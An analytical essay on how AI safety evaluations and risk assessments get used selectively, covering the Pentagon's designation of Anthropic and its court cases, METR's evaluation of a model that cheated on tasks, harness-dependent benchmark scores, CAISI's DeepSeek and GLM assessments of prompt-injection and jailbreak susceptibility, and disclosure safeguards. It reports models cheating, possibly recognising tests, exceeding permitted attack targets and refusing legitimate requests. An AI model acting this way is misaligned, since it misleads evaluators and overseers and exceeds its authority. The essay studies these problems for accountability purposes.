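The four-page written risk assessment came afterwards, dated 2 March, the next working day. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote it, although the department's rules called for an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that AI models are easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's demands in the negotiations, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and a question one of its executives had asked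 about the use of Claude in an operation. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. In a brief to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) said that it did not receive the formal determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

The central technical claim, which Michael made to the court on 17 March, was that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see or change a model once the department had installed it. Michael's next statement, a week later, dealt only with the danger that a future version might contain something harmful. Government lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and their remaining argument was that they could not trust Anthropic.

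Trust in a supplier is a legitimate concern, particularly when the department plans to install each new model within 30 days. The less time the department has to test an update, the more it must rely on the company that made it. But in the assessment, Michael did not discuss the department's existing tests of new models or explain why they would miss a harmful change. The department also did not document any alternative it had considered, such as longer tests or a different supplier.

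The government also kept dealing with the company. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, and according to news reports cited by Judge Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. She concluded that none of this was consistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

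The phase-out is weaker evidence than Michael's email, because a buyer may need to keep using a product it distrusts until a replacement is ready. The other agencies may also have judged the risk differently. The email is harder to reconcile with his assessment, because a new contract could have settled a dispute about terms but would have done little to stop a company that wanted to sabotage its own product.

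The department does not easily pass the symmetry check. In January it accepted imperfect alignment in order to move faster, but in March it treated the possibility that Claude would not cooperate as intolerable. Both positions could be consistent, because a commander may fear a model that refuses to act in battle much more than one that sometimes acts wrongly, and MacCoun's standard of proof allows people to weigh errors differently. To apply that reasoning fairly, the department would have had to compare how often Claude and its competitors refused legitimate military requests. Its main example was a set of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

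### Two courts and two rulings

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so two courts reviewed it. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in how the department obtained AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that found the model unsuitable could just not buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

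On 25 September the appeals court ruled for the department by two votes to one, a month after Judge Lin ruled against it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law has a broader definition of a supply-chain risk. The two courts also drew different conclusions from much the same record.

| Issue | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
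|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Less drastic measures | No sign that officials had considered any | The department had shown that none would do |
| Procedures the department skipped | Could have affected the decision | Harmless error |
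| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The majority in Washington upheld the designation without finding that Anthropic was a saboteur. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate an installed model. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that they relied on the refusals at another agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. They considered it reasonable to fear that a model might not cooperate during combat and people might die as a result. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the second law as also requiring malicious intent.

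The appeals ruling shows that the designation can be lawful, but not that the risk assessment was good. The judges asked whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable and deferred to him on national security, a standard that a thin assessment can meet. Judge Lin found that the stated reasons were a pretext, but she did not decide whether Claude was reliable enough for any particular military use. Neither court had an estimate of the likelihood of a harmful update or a refusal in combat, because the department had never made one.

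The case is still open. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of retaliation, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Foretek (2026) reported on 18 November in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government had opposed the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin's injunction blocks the designation under the first law, but the department can still use the second law to keep Claude out of its contracts.

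## How AI safety evaluations can be made to serve a programme

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk without measuring how often Claude or its competitors refused legitimate requests. AI companies and government institutes do run tests that produce such figures, but the same model can look harmless or alarming depending on the choices the testers make.

Suppose, for instance, that a company has promised to add expensive safeguards to any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks. (The company is invented.) Its new model succeeds on 20 per cent of attempts at any task. If testers allow one attempt at each task, the model scores about 20 per cent and needs no new safeguards. If they allow ten independent attempts and count a single success as a pass, it scores about

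1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

or 89 per cent. Neither rule is dishonest. The first suits an attacker who would trip an alarm by failing once, and the second suits an attacker who can keep trying.

The company could also keep the score down by choosing harder tasks or by putting little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do through methods such as better prompts, more computing time and tools. A model that succeeds has the ability, at least under those conditions, but it may fail only because the testers gave up too soon. A company that stops as soon as the score is comfortably low therefore gets a reassuring result with little effort. It can then withhold the details by saying that they would help attackers, which is often true.

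Unlike reactor builders, who never had a reason to advertise a high chance of a meltdown, AI companies don't always want a low score. A model's skill at finding software flaws is dangerous in the hands of criminals, but it also appeals to businesses that want their own software checked. A company might therefore prefer a high score in its advertising and a low one when it applies its safety rules.

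### How testers treat cheating

In June, the non-profit AI testing group METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended almost entirely on one scoring rule. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

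| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

A made-up example shows why the rule matters. A model tries 12 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves five honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 5 in 12, or 42 per cent, and a time horizon below 16 hours. Excluding the three disputed tasks gives 5 in 9, or 56 per cent, and a horizon above 16 hours. Counting cheating as success gives 8 in 12, or 67 per cent, and an even longer horizon. Long tasks are scarce, so a few disputed results can change the estimate a lot. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of METR's 228 tasks are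 meant to take 16 hours or more.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It already had a rule that cheating counts as failure, so it did not choose the rule to suit the result, and it published all three figures. Someone else could easily quote only one. A company that wanted to stay below a danger threshold could cite 11 hours, and a campaigner for a pause could cite 270 hours. These two uses are projections from older cases such as the reactor study, and nothing in METR's post suggests that either has happened.

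METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and said that it had not changed any conclusion at their request. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

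METR found the cheating partly reassuring. It reasoned that a company able to notice and report fairly open misbehaviour would probably also notice something worse, and that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. This resembles Team B's argument about Soviet submarine detectors, but the logic is better. Catching misbehaviour is evidence that the monitoring works, so catching none leaves more room for hidden misbehaviour. A well-behaved model would also produce no incidents, and METR thought that distinguishing it from a model that hides its misbehaviour would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. A company could quote only the reassuring part and present a record of cheating as evidence that its monitoring works.

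### The software around the model

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, gives two very different scores for Astra, a later OpenAI model. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. A model plays them through software called a harness, which passes it each position and controls what it remembers. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model decide which notes to keep. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

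The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the highest of the six levels that ARC Prize tried, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with OpenAI's features, so the harness explains nearly all of the difference between the best scores. The level hardly mattered with OpenAI's features, where every score was above 96 per cent. With the standard harness, scores ran from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, so anyone choosing the level could have made Astra look either mediocre or better than any earlier model.

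The standard harness is the right one for comparing companies, while OpenAI's features show what a customer could get from Astra. It is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9 per cent, achieved with OpenAI's features, spread widely beside Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is still an enormous gain over Sol. TNW also reports that the chip-maker Nvidia built a harness that took a competing model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level.

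OpenAI had a reasonable case for its own features. In July, before Astra's results came out, it had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness understated Sol's ability. The timing counts in OpenAI's favour, but it began to investigate because a low score had puzzled it, and companies are less likely to question a harness that makes their model look good. If the same settings tripled Sol's score, the 7.8 per cent was also the wrong figure to compare with Astra's 99.9. ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of result in future, clearly labelled, and did not claim that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence.

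OpenAI also changed figures in its launch announcement after publishing it. According to TNW, Fortune magazine compared archived copies and found that five measures had changed. The rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back again. A competing Anthropic model's score on a mathematics test fell from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then settled at 83, although two of Anthropic's other scores rose. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford used the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to say what changed when they revise a figure. His explanation is plausible, and a handful of revisions in both directions is weak evidence of manipulation, but his rule would help readers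 whether or not the figures were manipulated.

Developers also write safety tests. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. OpenAI reported that Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Building a test around a real failure makes sense, but a company that writes a test can also train a model to pass it without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI says that Sol ran without its normal safeguards, but not whether Astra did. A score of zero also means little unless readers know the number of trials, as with the reactors that had run without a core melt.

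### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

Government testers have their own sponsors. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found little change in its main tasks, but Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed the centre to evaluate advanced Chinese models. The centre also had to assess the capabilities of "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition and possible security flaws or foreign influence.

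The first Chinese company the centre examined in depth was DeepSeek, which had startled the industry in January 2025 with R1, a strong model with low training costs. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The centre compared three of them (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks, including some that were public and others it had built privately with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, summarised the results.

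| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model led on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks |
| Cost | One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance |
| Hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in its work |
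| Jailbreaking | With a common trick, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American models |
| Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading ones |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025 |

"Twelve times as likely" could mean 12 per cent against 1 or 96 per cent against 8, and a buyer would want to know which. The jailbreaking result is more informative because it gives both rates. The rise in downloads is measured from the month R1 came out, so a low starting point makes it look dramatic. A download also does not show that anyone used the model.

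In the same announcement, Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His first claim exaggerates a result that did favour the American models. His second goes well beyond the evidence, because tests of three models from one Chinese company provide no information about French or Canadian models. NIST wrote only that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose" risks.

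MeriTalk, which covers government technology, noted that the full report was more cautious than the Secretary. The centre called its results preliminary, acknowledged limitations in its measures and said it was not claiming that any model was better than another, even on a specific task. This disclaimer should not carry too much weight, because agencies often attach similar wording to tests of commercial products and it is hard to reconcile with a list of findings about which models did better.

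News coverage introduced further errors. MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek's models cost 35 per cent more, but if the American model costs 35 per cent less, DeepSeek's costs about 54 per cent more (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54). Tom's Hardware reported the lead on "almost every benchmark" as a lead on all of them. Carelessness is enough to explain these errors, since the first favoured DeepSeek and the second its competitors.

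Politicians quickly used the report. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Congressman Darin LaHood hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking result is a fair argument for keeping the tested models away from official email. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies drew a broader conclusion. He told Axios that the evaluation confirmed that Chinese models were easier to subvert, "like Huawei on steroids".

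### Critics of the DeepSeek report

The harshest criticism came from Hartford, who develops "uncensored" models and so had a stake of his own. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report a "political hit piece" and pointed out that the centre had found no hidden back door or spying in the models. He also accused it of conflating the use of DeepSeek's online service, which sends data to China, with running a downloaded copy, which need not send data anywhere. He complained that outsiders could not check the private benchmarks and that the centre had not tested other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, or looked for American bias in American models.

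Hartford is right about downloaded copies, but hijacking does not depend on where a model runs. An AI agent on a company's own computer can still open an email containing hidden instructions and send passwords to whoever wrote it. His complaint about missing comparisons is only partly right, since gpt-oss is also an open-weight model. Testing several more open-weight models would have helped show how much of the weakness was particular to DeepSeek. Private benchmarks prevent companies from training their models on the answers, but outsiders cannot check the questions. The mandate explains why the centre looked only for Chinese government narratives, but the result cannot show that American models are free of bias.

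Hartford concluded that the evaluation was industrial policy in disguise. Lutnick was open about his aim, promising that his department would ensure continued American leadership in AI. But his motive does not show that the testers got their results wrong. Their later publications, which included some findings that suited him less, are better evidence of whether they did.

### The assessments of 2026

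In May 2026 the centre judged a new DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. The centre said that it had chosen its own benchmarks before seeing the results. It also found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. This largely reversed the finding on cost from the previous September.

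To combine nine benchmarks into one score, the centre borrowed a method from the study of school examinations. It takes the chance that a model solves a task to be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task, and then finds the values that best fit the results. On the centre's scale V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 or 13 times as good (3^2.3 ≈ 12.5).

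Critics disputed how the centre had arrived at such a large gap. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced most of it to three benchmarks: a set of hacking challenges, a private test of translating software into another programming language, and a set of abstract puzzles. Simple averages of the centre's scores support this.

| Benchmarks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
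| The three disputed ones | 76 per cent | 41 per cent |
| The other six | 92 per cent | 88 per cent |

The centre gave five fields equal weight, and two of them had only one benchmark each. As a result, the three disputed benchmarks, out of nine in total, carry half the weight. The rule is still defensible, because without it three mathematics contests would together count three times as much as hacking. Hard tests also separate strong models better than tests that nearly all of them pass. A better objection is that the centre ran V4 on only part of the hacking set and estimated the rest.

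Florian Brand, who wrote most of the criticism, also thought that the centre's simple harness failed to bring out what the models could do, because companies train them to work with more elaborate software. But that applies to American models too, so a better harness might not shrink the gap. Brand and Nathan Lambert cite an index from the research group Epoch AI that shows a gap of three to seven months, though Lambert thinks the American models are further ahead than Brand does.

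The centre's next assessment was more favourable to a Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable as an American model from the previous December. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, so Kaushik's remark about Chinese models in general looks premature. The centre also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did and never refused to help write software exploits.

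In the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from GLM-5.2's Chinese developer. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it, so a tester who wanted the model to look bad could have left it out. CAISI also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models when measuring ability. That is the right way to find the most a model can do, but ordinary customers cannot buy the version it tested.

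These two assessments are fairly good evidence that the centre's technical staff were not writing conclusions on request. Lutnick still used the 2025 report selectively.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller gap when it looked only at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The finding does not carry over to other abilities, since the American scores for V4 show how much the gap varies between fields. The headline of Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) did not mention that the finding was limited to hacking, although the article did. An official can quote eight months to stress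 America's lead or four to stress the danger of open models.

### Who can see the results

The public may see less of this work. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. He let the National Security Agency's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials, asking them to let the centre keep publishing where possible. He argued that open results help other researchers, and that the centre's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

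If there was such an order, it did not stop every assessment. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July, and The Decoder later described a joint evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, by an American and a British institute. They found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking but would comply with requests for help with it.

Secrecy has a good justification, because attackers may learn what works from a full account of a hacking test. But the public would get a biased picture, even from accurate results, if the government published the faults of Chinese models and classified those of American ones. So far this is only a possibility, and the centre's reports on Chinese models also include American models' scores.

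The centre's duties add to the concern. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it must evaluate American and adversary systems while also resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre changed its name to match. The new term implies more than any test has established. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*, the order for now applies the term to the same technologies as before.

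### Dangerous abilities as a reason to hurry or to slow down

Weinberger argued that nuclear winter made his weapons programmes more urgent. An official could similarly respond to a model that breaks into computers by asking for money to build a better one, or by reserving such models for the armed forces. American statements from 2026 come close to this argument.

The closest example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed in late September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to develop advanced systems safely while preserving America's technological advantage. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons,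 commission outside assessments and set up independent board committees. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that by working together "we can win safely". He treated safety as a condition of winning the race, unlike Weinberger, who had used the danger itself as a reason to continue.

The other official documents do not make Weinberger's argument either. Hegseth's January memorandum argued for speed on the grounds of competition, not because a test had shown that a model was dangerous. Trump's June order gave security agencies control over some test results, but that is different from reserving the models for military use. The argument that a measured danger justifies more money or faster military adoption therefore remains largely a projection from the nuclear cases.

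The British findings could support several policies. According to The Decoder, the institute warned that the narrowing gap gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. A government might respond by restricting open models or by giving its defenders better AI sooner. Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued after the release of V4 that the more important contest was over whose models people adopt, which would mean that even a comfortable lead in test scores is no reason to relax.

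Other politicians have cited the dangers of AI as a reason to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders co-sponsored a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties as severe as those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. It also cites a poll in which 79 per cent of Americans considered AI safety more important than having the most advanced models. In October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under pressure from lawmakers and some company executives for stronger safeguards. TechRadar says the task force has 120 days to make recommendations and will review how companies report breaches and hacks.

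People who want to slow AI development can misuse test results too. OpenAI's figure of 48 per cent came from a model without its normal safeguards, so a campaigner who leaves out that condition exaggerates the everyday risk. A supporter of faster development who quotes only Astra's zero understates it. Either would be more convincing if they said in advance what result would change their mind. Someone who thinks a high hacking score justifies building faster should accept that a low score weakens that case, and someone who would pause after a failed test should be able to say what kind of pass would let work resume.

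### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

The centre has mixed duties, as did the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power while regulating it. But the centre works through voluntary agreements and cannot stop anyone from releasing a model, so it can do less harm or good than the commission could.

Comparing American models with Chinese ones also recalls the missile gap, since in both cases officials measured a rival and used the result to promote a programme at home. The evidence is much better this time, because American analysts in 1957 could not inspect a Soviet missile, whereas the centre downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. A critic with enough computing power can do the same and find a mistake within weeks. Nobody can check a closed model this way without the developer's help.

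The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on who does the testing. America's nuclear weapons laboratories also assessed their own designs, but they worked for a government that owned the warheads and could show secret data to outsiders such as JASON. An AI company owns the model, designs many of the tests, decides what to publish and advertises the scores to customers. Outside testers need its cooperation, as METR did with Sol. One firm may combine roles that a weapons programme divides among a laboratory, a contractor and a programme office. AI developers may therefore have more room to be selective than the nuclear cases suggest.

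AI tests are far easier to repeat, whereas no scientist could burn a modern city to settle the argument about smoke. ARC Prize ran Astra with 12 combinations of harness and reasoning effort, for about $17,000 to $50,000 each, and published all the scores. A critic can come close to a real symmetry check by running two companies' models through the same test, or one model through two versions of it.

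Unlike ageing plutonium, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. METR saw Sol cheat and reason about the test environment. A good result may therefore partly reflect the model's skill at recognising a test.

AI findings also go out of date much sooner. Thirteen years passed between JASON's first and second reviews of plutonium ageing, and people could reasonably quote the first for most of that time. The centre's finding that DeepSeek's best model cost more than an American equivalent held for seven months, until a new model largely reversed it. A politician who repeated it in the summer of 2026 would have been quoting an accurate test of a model DeepSeek had already replaced.

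## Safeguards and how well they have worked

A politician who repeats an outdated finding about DeepSeek is easy to correct, because CAISI published both the old result and the new one. Selective use is harder to correct when a programme office controls who does the study, what is published and what action follows. Reformers usually propose four safeguards: an assessor whom the programme neither chooses nor pays, publication of the full report, thresholds set before the results are known, and a duty to explain any departure from a finding. Each addresses a different kind of selection, so a programme can adopt one and still be selective in other ways.

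### What each safeguard can catch

Independent assessors are most useful against slanted estimates. A programme's own analysts may choose the milder assumption every time without noticing, and people with no stake in the project are more likely to question it. But assessors answer the question they are given. In the hypothetical fuel depot example, the navy could hire fully independent engineers and still ask them only about fires inside the depot. The engineers also could not control how officials quoted their findings.

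Publishing an assessment helps with misquotation, since anyone can compare the report with the minister's speech. The authors should approve the summary, because most people will read nothing else, as the Lewis review found with the reactor study. Readers also need to see the dissents. The secret American estimate on Iraq in October 2002 included the Energy Department's doubts about the aluminium tubes. In the published version, the government said only that "some" specialists disagreed, so the public could not tell that the dissenters included the people who knew most about centrifuges. Publication does not help when nobody commissioned a study, and outsiders cannot check a figure if the data behind it are secret.

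Fixing a threshold in advance exposes officials who later move it to fit the result, but not a sponsor who chooses a lenient test, such as one that allows an AI model a single attempt at each hacking task. The sponsor therefore has to fix the test in advance too.

The duty to explain applies to officials who would otherwise ignore a finding. Congress made Weinberger put his reasons about nuclear winter in writing, so anyone can check them for a double standard. But written reasons may not be the real ones. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's stated reasons for designating Anthropic were a pretext.

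### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the American economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately identified conditions under which sellers disclose bad news without being forced to. Their argument also applies to a programme office with a test result. The office can withhold the result but cannot falsify it, because the audience can verify whatever it publishes. The audience also knows the result exists.

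Suppose the test measures how often a system fails, and that rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent are equally likely. If every office stayed silent, the audience would assume the average, 30 per cent. An office with 10 or 20 would therefore publish its result. Silence would then mean 30, 40 or 50, with an average of 40, so an office with 30 would publish too. That would leave 40 and 50, with an average of 45, so an office with 40 would also publish. Only an office with 50 would have nothing to gain by publishing, so the audience would correctly take silence to mean 50 per cent.

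The argument breaks down if the audience is unsure whether a result exists. Suppose that only half the offices have run the test and the others cannot prove that they have not. If the offices with results of 40 and 50 keep quiet, they make up 20 per cent of all offices, and the average failure rate behind a silence is

(0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 45) / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 34 per cent.

An office with a result of 30 still does better by publishing it, but an office with 40 or 50 does better by withholding it, because it can then pass for one that never ran the test.

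Classification has a similar effect, because it gives every office an acceptable reason to withhold information. When NNSA blacked out JASON's summary on plutonium, readers could not infer that the text was unfavourable to the agency. Officials who can declassify only what suits them have the same advantage as offices that withhold figures of 40 or 50.

Missing results are even harder to notice when readers don't know how many studies there were. Suppose a safe system passes a certain test 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 10 per cent of the time. A single pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. But if the office runs the test 20 times and publishes only one pass, the pass is very weak evidence of safety, because an unsafe system would pass at least once 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, if the runs are independent). The published result is genuine, but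 readers who don't know about the other 19 runs can't draw conclusions from their absence or ask to see them.

American drug companies had to tell the regulator about trials they meant to use in seeking approval, which made it possible to count the antidepressant trials that went unpublished. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared 74 registered trials with the medical journals. The regulator had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive.

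A register of this kind restores the condition that Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on. A fixed timetable partly restores it too, since people notice when a report fails to arrive. METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers several AI companies, to be repeated periodically rather than tied to model releases. The companies still approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

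### Whether independent review changes decisions

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an assessor comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The researchers and the state regulator moved about half of 473 factories, picked at random, to a new system. Under this system, the regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings.

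Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the choice of auditor alone mattered. Inspectors can also recheck the smoke from a chimney much more easily than the odds of a virus escaping from a laboratory.

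Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on weapons programmes, and the evidence there is weaker. GAO has typically reported that agencies carry out about three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. That figure includes small changes as well as large ones, and some agencies would have made them anyway. Auditors may also avoid recommending changes they expect an agency to refuse.

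The Nunn–McCurdy law, which prompted the Pentagon's 2024 review of the Sentinel missile, is a closer test of how well thresholds work. If a programme's unit cost rises far enough above its estimate, the programme must end unless the defence secretary certifies, among other things, that it is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. GAO counted 74 breaches of the law's thresholds by 47 programmes between 1997 and 2009, although the less serious ones required only a report to Congress. Most of the programmes survived, and some no doubt deserved to. The count has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many sponsors kept costs down for fear of a breach. But the law lets the department that wants the weapon certify it, which weakens the threat of cancellation.

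Reviewers of the reactor study and the Kansas laboratory had more effect on what officials could credibly claim than on what they built. The reviewers had not asked for a different outcome in either case, so review did not fail. Reviewers do need a secure budget, however, since Hegseth was able to halve the Pentagon's operational test office with one order.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, one of the AI industry's best-known advance commitments, matched levels of dangerous ability with the safeguards each would require. The company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that drops this pledge.

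In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models become available before such trials finish. The company added that politicians had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth, and that one firm might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report describing security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

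Competition was also part of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the world could become less safe. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reported, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

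Some of this is convincing. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in ambiguous cases rather than reading doubtful results in its own favour. It also changed the policy openly and before its models reached the higher levels, whereas a company acting in bad faith might have kept the pledge and reinterpreted a test. But ambiguous results are a better reason for widening safety margins than for dropping the pledge to pause. Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023, and such a pledge matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage.

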